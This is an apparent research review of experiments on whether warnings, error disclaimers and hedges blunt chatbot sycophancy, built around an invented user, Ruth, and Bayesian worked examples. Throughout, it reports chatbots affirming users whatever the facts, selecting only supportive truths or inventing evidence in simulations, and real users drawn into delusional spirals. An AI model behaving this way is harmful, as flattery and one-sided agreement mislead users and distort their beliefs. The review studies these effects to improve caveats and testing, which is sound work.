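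Other warnings about a chatbot's slant have had larger effects. The intent disclosure in the UK experiment removed nearly 7 points out of 100. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), the experiment on economic misconceptions from earlier sections, found that a strong warning of bias against the user's own party reduced persuasion by 0.34 points on a scale from 0 to 4, or 8.5 out of 100. A milder version reduced it by 0.27 points. Telling users that ChatGPT had a bias in no particular direction, which AI companies try to correct, reduced persuasion significantly less than the two warnings of party bias did.

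It is tempting to conclude that a warning works if it gives the direction of the bias. A sycophancy warning does that too, but Ruth would have to argue against herself to act on it. (A later section looks at why people might believe such a warning and keep the belief anyway.)

The experiments also differ in too many other ways to show that this is the reason. The political warnings described deliberate persuasion, while the banner described a tendency to agree. The political experiments also covered public issues rather than personal quarrels, and they used different measures. A better test would give the same warning to two groups discussing the same topics, one with a chatbot that agrees with them and one with a chatbot that disagrees. No published experiment appears to have done this.

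Trust ratings would have been a poor guide to which warnings changed beliefs. In the experiments by Orchinik and Rand, the warning changed attitudes but lowered trust in generative AI by only 0.83 points out of 100, which could be due to chance. The two sycophancy banners lowered trust in the chatbot but had no clear effect on how strongly people felt they were in the right. The two trust ratings aren't quite comparable, since one is about generative AI in general and the other about a particular chatbot. Still, a company that chose between caveats by asking users how much they trusted the system could easily pick the one that changes their beliefs less.

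### When the chatbot gives the warning itself

Ruth's caveat came from the chatbot, at the end of a reply that took her side. No published experiment appears to have tested a chatbot that warns users about its own sycophancy while still affirming them. Ibrahim and colleagues tested only banners, and their chatbot had instructions that kept it from confirming what the banner said, so their results may not apply to a caveat within a reply.

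A warning in the chatbot's reply could work better than a banner because it appears closer to the doubtful claim and can draw on the conversation. For example, the chatbot could tell Ruth, "I have been taking your side, and I know nothing about your colleague except what you've told me." A banner can only give a general warning that the chatbot may agree with people who are wrong.

But it could also work worse. A chatbot that admits to a fault may seem honest, and users may then trust the rest of the reply more. Research on human advisers offers some support for this, since people sometimes followed advice more closely after the adviser disclosed a conflict of interest. Users may also take the warning as ordinary politeness, especially if the next reply praises them again. Ruth might read "I tend to agree with people" as one more friendly remark.

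The most cautious assumption is that a general warning about sycophancy will have about as little effect in a reply as it does in a banner. Older research on corrections suggests that a warning is more likely to work if it refers to the user's own evidence, but that research didn't involve a chatbot that kept affirming the mistaken belief.

A company could run the missing experiment by showing one group the warning in a banner and another group the same warning, word for word, in the chatbot's replies. It would have to keep the rest of the replies equally affirming, because a model instructed to warn users about its sycophancy might also agree with them less. The less affirming replies might then change users' minds, and the company would wrongly credit the warning.

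## Warning of errors in general and hedging particular claims

ChatGPT shows all its users the same general error warning: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." A hedge on a particular claim could in principle help users more, by showing them which claims to doubt. Most experiments on these two kinds of caveat use factual questions, so researchers can check whether a caveat helped people answer correctly more often.

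### What a hedge can add

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 20 of them wrong. A general error warning might correct a user who thought the chatbot was always right, but every answer would still seem equally doubtful. Now suppose the chatbot hedges on 15 of the 20 wrong answers and 10 of the 80 right ones. Then 15 of the 25 hedged answers are wrong (60%), compared with 5 of the 75 others (about 7%). A user with limited time could check the 25 hedged answers and accept the rest.

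The general rule is a form of Bayes' theorem:

odds that a hedged answer is wrong = odds that any answer is wrong × (share of wrong answers with a hedge ÷ share of right answers with a hedge)

In the example, the odds that an answer is wrong start at 20 to 80, or 0.25. The chatbot hedges on 75% of wrong answers and 12.5% of right ones, a ratio of 6. Multiplying the starting odds by this ratio gives odds of 1.5 for a hedged answer, or three wrong answers for every two right ones. If a chatbot hedges at random, the ratio is 1, and a hedge is no more informative than a general error warning.

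In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of research on how people deal with AI errors, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) distinguish skepticism, verification and reliance. Skepticism is recognizing that an answer may be wrong or need checking. Verification is checking it against another source, which may not reveal the error. Reliance is acting on the answer. People can doubt an answer and still follow it, or reject it without checking.

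Nearly all the studies in the review measured reliance, but few measured skepticism directly, so when a caveat fails, researchers often can't tell whether people never doubted the answer, doubted it but didn't check, or checked and missed the error. Blanchard and his co-authors conclude that general warnings are among the easiest caveats for an organization to add, but have the weakest and most mixed effects.

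### General error warnings

*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested ChatGPT's warning on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student diagnosed three cases, each written to fit either of two diagnoses. The students then read feedback, supposedly from ChatGPT, that argued for the diagnosis they had rejected, and they could change their answer. They changed it in 15.3% of cases without the warning and 15.9% with it.

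The title overstates the evidence. The odds ratio for changing a diagnosis was 1.09, where 1 would mean no difference, but its 95% interval ran from 0.46 to 2.59. From a starting rate of 15.3%, that interval corresponds to rates from about 8% to about 32%, so the warning could have halved or doubled the rate of switching.

On average, the students moved 15% of the way from their own answer towards ChatGPT's advice, compared with 30% in earlier research on how people take advice. The researchers suspect that students already discounted ChatGPT so heavily that a warning could hardly lower its influence further. A warning could have more effect on someone like Ruth, who relies on a chatbot enough to let it draft her complaint. The ambiguous cases also had no correct diagnosis, so even a clear effect on switching would not have shown that the warning improved anyone's decisions.

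ChatGPT's warning did no better in an experiment with a misleading article. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments using a one-sided case for trickle-down economics written by ChatGPT. Trickle-down economics is the idea that tax cuts for companies and high earners eventually benefit everyone. In the first experiment, 603 Americans read either this article or an unrelated one. Some saw ChatGPT's warning after the misleading article. Others first read a 174-word passage explaining that AI systems absorb human biases and sometimes produce false claims.

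The short warning had no significant effect on people's trust in AI-generated information or on how much they agreed with the article's claims. The longer passage lowered trust, by a *d* of roughly 0.4 if the groups were equal in size, but it didn't significantly reduce agreement with the claims. With about 100 people per group, the experiment could have missed a small reduction.

In the second experiment, an added correction of the article's claims reduced the article's influence but did not remove it, consistent with research on the continued influence effect. Only the passage and the correction together removed it. Discrediting AI as a source may therefore help when added to a specific correction, even if it does little alone.

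The passage lowered trust more than the sycophancy banners in the previous section did, but it had no clear effect on belief. As with the AI labels on policy messages, this may be because the article's arguments didn't depend on who wrote them.

Some general warnings hardly change trust either. In the first study in *AI talking science* (Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 508 people in Germany read a chat about nanoparticles in sunscreen. About half of them also saw a caveat that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and possibly of poor quality. The caveat had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its information. People who saw the caveat rated the chatbot as slightly less objective, but the difference was smaller than the minimum the researchers had set in advance for a meaningful effect.

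These results don't show that the effect was zero. Converted to *d*, the three estimated reductions are about 0.14, 0.12 and 0.2, similar to the drops in trust and perceived objectivity that Ibrahim and colleagues found with more people per group. But the study measured only perceptions, and the chatbot's information was correct, so lower trust would not have been an improvement. More than half the participants failed a question about whether they had read anything about the data sources. Excluding them did not change the results much, so inattention alone is unlikely to explain the weak effect.

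### The same kind of warning inside a reply

All these warnings appeared outside the chatbot's own words. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) put one at the end of each piece of advice, telling people to check it and fit it to their own problem because the chatbot might not have information about all the circumstances. Their 400 participants answered two logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. After each answer, they saw advice from GPT-4o and could change their answer. The researchers arranged for the advice on the logic questions to be right about half the time.

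Two other groups saw different changes to the advice. For one, the researchers highlighted words that the model had been unsure of. For the other, they removed the explicit answer, so that participants had to work out what the advice implied. These were the results for the logic questions when the advice differed from the participant's first answer:

| Form of advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice rejected | Ratio |
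|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% | 1.17 |
| With general warning | 71% | 56% | 1.62 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% | 1.35 |
| With answer only implied | 58% | 63% | 1.54 |

The ratio is the share of right advice people followed divided by the share of wrong advice they followed. A ratio of 1 means they couldn't tell the two apart. Highlighting and implied answers made people reject more wrong advice but also appeared to make them follow less of the right advice. The general warning was the only change that significantly raised the ratio.

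That result is some evidence against the view that specific caveats work and general ones don't. But the general warning didn't significantly raise the ratio for the bean jars or significantly improve final accuracy on either task. The researchers also tested the ratio twelve times, for three kinds of advice on the logic questions and at three definitions of reliance on the jars. With that many tests, one result significant at the 5% level could easily be luck. The overall finding that caveats reduced reliance on bad advice without doing much to help people recognize it has better support than that one result.

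*Disclosures & Disclaimers* (Bo, Kumar and colleagues) provides a second hint that a general warning can help when it appears in the reply. In the study, 199 computer science students did a graded assignment with access to a GPT-4 tutor. For about half of them, the tutor ended each reply with a reminder to check its accuracy. The tutor was often wrong about the first question, and students' scores on it fell after they used the tutor. The drop averaged 0.05 marks out of 1 with the reminder and 0.14 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Students who got the reminder also wrote longer messages, averaging 26 words instead of 22.

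Of these studies, the classroom experiment most resembles an affirming dialogue. Students asked questions like "is option c correct?", and the researchers think the tutor's tendency to agree misled them. Their scores fell while their confidence in their answers rose by almost a point on a seven-point scale. A reminder to check may therefore offer some protection against being misled by an AI's agreement on a factual question. But the researchers produced the reminders by adding an instruction to the tutor's prompt, which could also have changed the rest of its replies.

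### Hedges on individual answers

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an early large test of verbal hedges, in which 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. One group got no AI answers, while three groups saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, based on real replies from Microsoft's Copilot. In two of those three groups, half the answers started with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems…"). Everyone could search the internet, and the AI answers included links to sources.

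| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI answers, no hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI answers, impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI answers, first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |

First-person hedges significantly lowered agreement and raised accuracy by about 9 percentage points. The changes with impersonal hedges were smaller and could have been due to chance, as could the difference between the two kinds of hedge. The study therefore doesn't establish that hedges work better in the first person.

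The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one. The hedges therefore can't have worked by showing people which answers to doubt. The AI was right on only four of the eight questions, and people did better without it. In that situation, almost anything that makes people rely less on the AI will help.

An unplanned analysis suggests how the hedges did work. This table shows how often people answered correctly, depending on whether the AI was right and whether it had hedged that answer:

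| Answer shown | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| From the AI that never hedged | 89% | 33% |
| Unhedged, from the AI with impersonal hedges | 95% | 33% |
| Hedged, from the AI with impersonal hedges | 83% | 48% |
| Unhedged, from the AI with first-person hedges | 93% | 44% |
| Hedged, from the AI with first-person hedges | 89% | 52% |

Impersonal hedges seem to have affected mainly the answers they were attached to. First-person hedges also appear to have made people warier of wrong answers that had no hedge, much as a successful general warning would. Participants' explanations fit this pattern. In the first-person group, 21% attributed the hedges to limitations of the AI, compared with 7% in the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often thought the question was hard or the sources disagreed. But each person saw only about two answers of each type, so these percentages are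 rough.

In the table, an impersonal hedge lowered people's accuracy by about 12 points when the AI's answer was right and raised it by about 15 points when the answer was wrong. If people reacted the same way to a better AI, hedging at random would help only if that AI was wrong more than about two-fifths of the time. A chatbot that is usually right would have to concentrate its hedges on its wrong answers to do more good than harm.

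First-person hedges also lowered people's intention to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale, although people's beliefs about how trustworthy it was hardly changed. A company that looked only at whether users wanted to come back would probably have rejected the wording that most improved users' answers.

### Matching the wording to the chance of error

A hedge's effect on people depends on its wording. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Zhou and colleagues measured how often people would rely on an AI's answer to a trivia question instead of looking it up. Participants relied on 4% of answers starting "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% starting "I'm pretty sure it's", and 96% starting "I am certain it's". Designers can therefore choose wordings that lead to very different levels of reliance, at least when people have little else to judge an answer by.

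*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether matching the wording to the model's confidence helps. The researchers measured confidence by the probabilities the model assigned to its possible answers or, for trivia questions, to its answer being true. 301 people then read the models' answers and explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Most participants knew too little about the multiple-choice topics to judge the answers themselves.

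With the models' ordinary explanations, people were too confident in the answers (the calibration gap) and worse than the models at telling right answers from wrong ones (the discrimination gap). A general warning could narrow the calibration gap by making people less confident overall, but it couldn't narrow the discrimination gap because it doesn't help them tell which answers are wrong.

In a further experiment, the researchers varied how confident the explanations sounded and how long they were. Both gaps narrowed when the wording matched the model's confidence in each answer. Among these studies, this is the best evidence that hedges can help by carrying information. It also shows that the information was already in the model but missing from its ordinary explanations.

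Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. A chatbot that hedges a claim and then supports it for three paragraphs may therefore weaken the hedge's effect. Ruth's chatbot would do this if it wrote "I can't be sure this was deliberate" and then gave a page of reasons to think it was.

Blanchard and colleagues describe a similar result from *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models*, a 2025 study by Kim and co-authors. Explanations made people rely more on an AI's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the reply cited sources or when the explanation visibly contradicted itself. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that sources help because they make answers easier to check, whereas an explanation can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to check.

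A caveat can also describe where an AI tends to fail, which is more specific than a general warning but broader than a hedge on a single claim. In a 2023 study by Cabrera and colleagues, included in the review, people who read such descriptions became better at catching an AI system's errors and at relying on it when they should, in three kinds of task. A company that knows its chatbot is unreliable on, say, drug doses could try telling users so, even if the chatbot can't produce a confidence estimate for each reply.

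### Whether chatbots hedge in the right places

A hedge is useful only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones, and the models researchers have tested aren't very good at hedging this way. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, prompted three models from 2024 to answer exam questions in five languages and to include a phrase showing how sure they were. When GPT-4o used its most confident wording, it was wrong 15% of the time on average, ranging from 11% in English to 18% in Mandarin. It was slightly more accurate when it sounded sure than when it hedged. Two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 were about equally accurate either way, so their hedges gave users almost no information about whether an answer was right.

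Newer models make fewer mistakes on questions like these, but their hedges may still miss the mistakes that remain. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) found that language models describe likelihoods consistently, but their wording doesn't match the probabilities well. The models did worse when they had to describe uncertainty. Combining them with separate statistical methods was not enough to solve the problem, so a company has to check the wording as well as the numbers behind it.

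The highlighting that Bo, Wan and Anderson tested can also put uncertainty in the wrong place. They marked a word in red if the model had given it a probability below about 37% when generating the text. But a word can have a low probability just because a synonym would fit equally well, and every word of a false claim can have a high probability. The highlighting looks like a precise caveat but is only loosely related to whether the advice is right, which may partly explain why it did so little to help people tell good advice from bad.

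A well-placed caveat in one language may not be enough in another. For each of three languages, Rathi and his co-authors also recruited 45 people who were bilingual in that language and English. Participants saw difficult geography questions and only the opening words of an AI's answer, then chose whether to rely on the AI or look the answer up. On average, they relied on about 65% of the answers that started with confident wording, ranging from 55% in French to 79% in Japanese.

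GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese than in English, but the same bilingual people were also more willing to rely on hedged answers in Japanese, where such phrases are common and often merely polite. To estimate the overall risk, the researchers multiplied how often people relied on confident wording by how often that wording accompanied a wrong answer. For GPT-4o, the result was 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. These estimates are rough because the two rates being multiplied came from different sets of questions. Still, a company can't assume that a translated hedge will have the same effect as the original.

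People also rely on answers that express neither confidence nor doubt even more than on answers that sound certain. Users therefore seem to treat the absence of a hedge as a reason for confidence. If a chatbot hedges only occasionally and leaves many of its errors unhedged, its unhedged replies could seem more reliable than they are.

### Hedging an affirming reply

None of these experiments tested a hedge in a conversation that affirmed the user's view of themselves or of a conflict. Most participants had no personal reason to prefer one answer, and they could often act on their doubt. In the first-person group of the medical experiment, people reported searching the internet for 34% of hedged answers, compared with 23% of unhedged ones. Ruth can't look up her colleague's motives, but a hedge could include a suggestion that she ask about the invitation list.

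Much of an affirming reply also contains nothing to hedge. A chatbot can mark the claim "He left you off on purpose" as uncertain, but its praise for Ruth's instincts and the complaint it has drafted for her aren't claims of the same kind. It could hedge every factual statement in its reply and still leave her with a strong impression that it is on her side.

Hedges could become sycophantic. A chatbot that tends to agree with users may hedge when a user sounds hesitant and drop the hedge when she sounds certain, even though her evidence is the same. The hedge would then reflect her confidence and be missing when she most needed it. A company can check for this before recruiting participants by giving the chatbot the same facts in a hesitant and a certain tone and comparing how often it hedges.

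## Why a belief can survive a warning that was believed

Someone can believe a sycophancy warning, trust the chatbot less because of it, and still finish the conversation more convinced than before. This follows from ordinary probability if the user discounts the chatbot's agreement only partly, even though it seems irrational.

### A worked example

Suppose Ruth starts 60% sure that her colleague left her off the invitation on purpose. (The numbers here are invented.) An honest adviser who heard her story would agree with her 90% of the time if she was right and 30% if she was wrong. By Bayes' theorem, each agreement multiplies the odds that she is right by 0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3. The first raises her odds from 1.5 to 4.5, a probability of about 82%.

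Suppose she believes a sycophancy warning and concludes that half of the chatbot's replies would agree with her whatever the facts, while the other half are honest. The chance of agreement is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95 if she is right and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65 if she is wrong. The multiplier drops from 3 to about 1.46, and one affirmation raises her confidence only to 69%.

But if she treats each reply in the chat as new, independent evidence, ten affirmations multiply her odds by 1.46 ten times and raise her confidence to about 98.5%.

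| Affirmations so far | No warning | Warned, with the same discount for every reply | Warned, and suspects the chatbot agrees with everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 69% | 69% |
| 3 | 98% | 82% | 72% |
| 5 | 99.7% | 91% | 70% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 98.5% | 67% |

If Ruth discounts every reply equally, three affirmations move her about as much as one did without the warning. The warning slows the rise in her confidence but doesn't change where it ends up. A stronger discount slows it more, but even if she thought that 90% of replies would agree with her regardless, ten affirmations would still bring her confidence to about 74%. They would have no effect only if she thought the chatbot was equally likely to agree whether she was right or wrong.

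In the last column, Ruth starts out thinking the chatbot is equally likely to be honest or to agree with everyone about everything, so each agreement is also evidence about the chatbot. After ten agreements in a row, she is about 83% sure that it agrees with everyone, and her belief about her colleague has fallen back towards 60%. A warning therefore protects her much better if she keeps revising her opinion of the chatbot during the chat than if she decides at the start to discount its answers by a fixed amount.

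The example explains the direction of the drift, but how fast it happens depends on the invented numbers.

The step from 69% to 98.5% depends on treating the replies as independent, but they aren't, because all ten come from one chatbot that has heard one side of the story. If they are one judgment repeated ten times, Ruth should stop at 69%. But Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, found that many people count such overlapping information more than once, though how strongly they do this varies a lot from person to person.

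Repetition has a similar effect even when people know it comes from one source. In *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity*, Weaver, Garcia and colleagues (2007) showed 177 students comments from a supposed focus group of five homeowners about preserving open space. Students who read one comment in favor rated the group's support at 4.66 out of 7. Those who read three comments in favor from three people rated it at 6.22, and those who read the same three comments from one person rated it at 5.43. One person's repetition had about half the effect of two extra supporters. The pattern held among students who correctly remembered how many people had spoken. The students were judging how popular an opinion was, not whether it was true, but Ruth could make a similar mistake by feeling that "everyone" would see the pattern her chatbot keeps mentioning.

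### What warnings do for an ideal reasoner

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated a user who makes none of these mistakes. She starts out 50% sure of a claim, such as that vaccines are safe. In each round she states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to how likely she thinks it is. The chatbot then privately draws two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. In an impartial reply, it reports one of the two at random. In a sycophantic reply, it reports whatever would most strengthen the opinion she just stated, even if it has to invent evidence.

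The researchers varied the share of sycophantic replies from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps and ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level. They counted a conversation as a "catastrophic delusional spiral" if the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood.

Users who assumed the chatbot was impartial hardly ever spiraled when it was. The rate of spiraling was already significantly higher when 10% of replies were sycophantic, and it reached 50% when all of them were. Fully sycophantic replies contain no information about the truth, so the first opinion a user happens to state determines what she ends up believing.

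Limiting the chatbot to true statements lowered the rate, but the rate still rose with sycophancy because the chatbot could choose which truths to mention. Ruth's chatbot could do the same by dwelling on the curt email and not mentioning how often people are left off invitations by accident.

The researchers also simulated a warned user, who knows exactly how the chatbot chooses its replies but not how often it is sycophantic. Like Ruth in the last column of the table, she estimates that rate and the truth together. She spiraled much less often, but when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic, she still spiraled significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot. From 60% upwards, she spiraled less because constant agreement made the sycophancy easy to detect. In this model, cutting a chatbot's sycophancy from 90% to 40% of replies could therefore increase the risk for warned users.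 A warned user was also more likely to spiral with a sycophantic chatbot limited to true statements than with one that could invent evidence, probably because selected truths are harder to recognize as sycophancy.

Chandra and colleagues compare this result to a finding in economics called Bayesian persuasion. In the standard example, 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be guilty. A prosecutor designs an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. An incriminated defendant is exactly 50% likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts 60 people despite knowing how the investigation works. The judge can't do better because the prosecutor controls what evidence exists. A warned user is in the same position if the chatbot is her only source.

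But an ideal reasoner can't go this wrong very often. When she is 99% sure of something, she is right 99% of the time, so if she starts at 50%, she can become 99% sure of a falsehood in only about 1% of conversations, averaged over all the levels of sycophancy she thought possible. The rate can be higher at some levels, and even a fraction of 1% is a lot of people when a chatbot has hundreds of millions of users. Still, the unwarned user spiraled in up to 50% of conversations, so in this model a warning that users fully understood and applied would prevent most spirals. If real warnings achieve much less, the main reason is probably that people don't reason like the simulated user.

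Real cases of delusion support this. Eugene Torres, an accountant, came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks thought he had made a mathematical discovery. Chat transcripts show that both men eventually suspected their chatbots were sycophantic, but both continued to spiral, according to Chandra and colleagues. In research they review, some people who noticed a chatbot's sycophancy became more skeptical, while others accepted it. One of those who accepted it said it was "manipulating you, just not in a bad way". *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) builds this into a mathematical model by adding the user's love of flattery and the quality of other sources. In that model, opinion tends to settle in one of two states, one of them delusional.

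### Becoming surer without learning anything

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, explain how someone can gain confidence without getting any closer to the truth. Suppose a user has seen some evidence, *d*₀, and gives each possible explanation *h* a probability, *p*(*h* | *d*₀). The user tells the chatbot one of these explanations, *h*\*, and the chatbot offers an example, *d*₁, that fits it. If the user takes the example as independent evidence, then averaging over every *h*\* the user might have stated and every example the chatbot might have given leads to:

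average of *p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁) = *p*(*h* | *d*₀)

The examples turn up exactly as often as the user already expects, so on average they cannot correct the user's beliefs. Across many users, the right explanation would be no more popular after the chats than before. But each user keeps seeing examples that fit the explanation they happened to state, and becomes surer of it. An unbiased source would draw its examples from the world, and some would eventually conflict with a wrong explanation.

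Batista and Griffiths tested this on 557 people with a version of a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to work out the rule, which was that all three numbers are even. Over three rounds, they guessed the rule, rated how likely their guess was to be right, and got another set of numbers from a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Many people guess something too narrow, such as "goes up by two". A chatbot that then offers 8, 10, 12 seems to confirm the guess, while 2, 8, 14 shows it is wrong.

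| How the chatbot chose its numbers | Found the rule | Change in confidence (0 to 100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from sets that fit the true rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| With no special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot had about the same effect as the one told to confirm people's guesses. People who saw random numbers found the rule five times as often as people who used the ordinary chatbot, though that comparison wasn't planned in advance. In the random-number group, 16% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of the group whose guesses the chatbot confirmed, but those dropouts are too few to explain a difference of more than 60 points in how confidence changed.

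In another group, the chatbot praised participants enthusiastically but had no instructions about which numbers to choose. Of that group, 11.8% found the rule, so the praise doesn't seem to have added to the harm done by the ordinary chatbot's choice of examples.

No one in this experiment saw a caveat, but it shows what a caveat would have to overcome. The chatbots instructed to confirm or contradict people's guesses could use only numbers that fitted the true rule, so users warned that "AI can make mistakes" would have found no mistakes in those numbers. A sycophancy warning could have made people doubt their guess, but they would still have had to think of the missing sequence 2, 8, 14 themselves or ask for it.

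Number puzzles have low stakes, and advice often contains more than confirming examples. The ordinary chatbot that Conlon and Schwardmann studied also raised arguments against the user's leaning. On tasks with a correct answer, it made people more confident that they had made the best decision, by 0.14 standard deviations, but their accuracy improved too. Greater confidence after a chat is a bad sign only if the user hasn't learned anything that justifies it.

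### Flattery that people see through

In the models, agreement counts as evidence, but agreement is also pleasant. In 2010 the marketing researchers Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta tested whether flattery still works on people who recognize it as insincere. Participants read a leaflet in which a new department store praised their sense of fashion. According to Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far*, they overwhelmingly recognized that the store was flattering them to sell them something.

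Some participants then had five seconds to answer each question about the store, while others had no time limit. The hurried group rated the store much more favorably. Chan and Sengupta concluded that people consciously correct for insincere flattery but keep a warmer first reaction underneath. That reaction also seemed to outlast the correction. When participants chose between a coupon for the flattering store and one for a store that hadn't flattered them, 54% of those who chose at once picked the flattering store, compared with 80% of those who chose three days later, according to the researchers' university in Hong Kong (HKUST, 2010).

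These results only loosely explain why sycophancy warnings fail, though they are often cited for that purpose. Chan and Sengupta measured a perception outcome, how people felt about the flatterer, and did not measure whether people believed they had good taste. Sycophancy warnings lowered people's opinion of the chatbot but had no clear effect on what they believed about their own conflict, which is almost the reverse pattern. Chan and Sengupta's experiments were also small by current standards, and one had 55 students, according to HKUST.

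The delay is the more useful part of the study for anyone testing caveats, because it suggests that a user's correction for flattery can wear off within days, as the sleeper effect predicts. Chan and Sengupta also found that people who first wrote about a trait they valued in themselves responded less to the flattery, while those who wrote about something they wanted to change responded more. Ruth opened the chat feeling excluded, so she may have been especially receptive to praise.

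### Feeling understood

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that their warnings failed because sycophancy may influence people through their feelings, while a warning affects what they consciously think of the chatbot. Neither sycophancy warning clearly changed how understood people felt (the estimated effects were at most *d* = 0.07).

The warnings left roughly unchanged both how understood people felt and how right they thought they were. That fits the explanation but is weak evidence for it, because it doesn't show that one causes the other. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, validation made people enjoy the chat more, but it was the one-sided facts that made them more certain. If that is true in general, a warning that made people doubt the facts could change their beliefs even if they still felt just as understood.

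Personal conflicts could be different because validation and information are hard to separate there. "Anyone would have been hurt by that" comforts Ruth and also makes a factual claim about how other people would react. Researchers could separate the two by having a chatbot express the same sympathy in every conversation, but endorse the user's interpretation in some and leave it open in others.

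### Other people's chatbots

A user can also accept a warning as true in general but think it doesn't apply to them. People tend to think that media influence others more than themselves, which is called the third-person effect. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that this effect may weaken general warnings, because people tend to act on a risk only when they feel personally at risk.

In the worked example, this would mean that Ruth uses the right multiplier for everyone except herself. She would sincerely believe the warning that chatbots flatter people, and she might discount a friend's story about a chatbot that took the friend's side. But she would treat her own chatbot's agreement as honest and go to 82% after one reply, as if she had never seen the warning.

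Some indirect evidence supports this. In one small study, users attributed a chatbot's agreement to how well they had worded their questions. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people often described the flattering chatbots as fair and honest, according to PsyPost. People who think praise is fair have no obvious reason to apply a warning about unfair praise to it. But no one appears to have asked warned users how likely the chatbot is to flatter them, and how likely it is to flatter someone else. Adding those two questions to an experiment would be an easy way to check.

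Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest that a warning might make people think they understand how the system works, and so rely on it more. Their results give this little support, because if either sycophancy warning had any effect, it was to slightly lower people's sense of being in the right.

### Why disclosing intent did more

Disclosing a campaign chatbot's aims roughly halved its influence in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's UK experiment. The sycophancy warnings had no clear effect on beliefs, but the difference may be smaller than it looks, because the longer warning could have removed anywhere from none to about 60% of the chatbot's influence, by the rough estimate in the section on sycophancy warnings. If the difference is real, it has several possible explanations, but no one has tested them in a chat where the chatbot agrees with the user.

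One explanation is that participants knew from the intent disclosure which side the chatbot would take, and that it would do so whatever the facts. They could ignore its support for the policy and consider only its arguments. Users warned that "It may agree with you even when you are wrong" don't learn how often this happens, so they may discount its agreement only partially, as in the worked example. The evidence is mixed, though. When Orchinik and Rand told people which side a political chatbot would argue for, it made no detectable difference beyond their general warning.

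Another possible reason is that the UK chatbot was trying to change people's views, while a sycophantic one supports a view they already hold. To resist the campaign, participants only had to keep their existing views. If a warning canceled all of the chatbot's influence on Ruth, she would still be 60% sure of her suspicion about her colleague, as she was before the chat. To become less sure than that, she would have to argue against her own suspicion.

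People may also find it easier to resist an argument than praise, because praise gives them less to dispute. With the intent disclosure, people rated the chatbot about 5 points colder out of 100 and the conversation 0.62 points more manipulative on a seven-point scale. The disclosure may therefore have made the chat less pleasant in a way the sycophancy warnings didn't, although the two studies used different measures.

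Finally, the intent disclosure may have been more informative, since many users already know that chatbots flatter. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite earlier research on advertising in which disclosures changed people's responses when they revealed a motive people didn't know about, but did little when the motive was obvious.

A company could test whether it helps to name the position the chatbot will take, as the intent disclosure does. Ruth's banner could say, "This chatbot will tell you that you are right to feel pushed out, whoever is at fault." This also makes clear that the chatbot will always take that position. But Ruth would still have to question a suspicion she already had, and she would still have few arguments to rebut. The new banner should change her belief more than "may agree with you" does if naming the position is what matters. If the other differences matter more, she will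 probably believe the banner and stay just as sure about her colleague.

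## How to test whether a caveat works

Most published experiments on chatbot caveats leave out something a company would want to know, such as how much the chatbot influenced users to begin with, whether the caveat had a lasting effect, or whether it also weakened correct beliefs. One experiment can measure all of these, but it needs a few thousand participants and a neutral chatbot for comparison.

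### Choosing the beliefs

The experiment should include factual questions with known answers as well as personal judgments like Ruth's. The team can give each participant several hard factual questions with two possible answers, then pick one of the questions at random for the chat. The chatbot agrees with whichever answer the participant chose. Some of those answers will be right and others wrong, so the team can see how a caveat affects belief in each.

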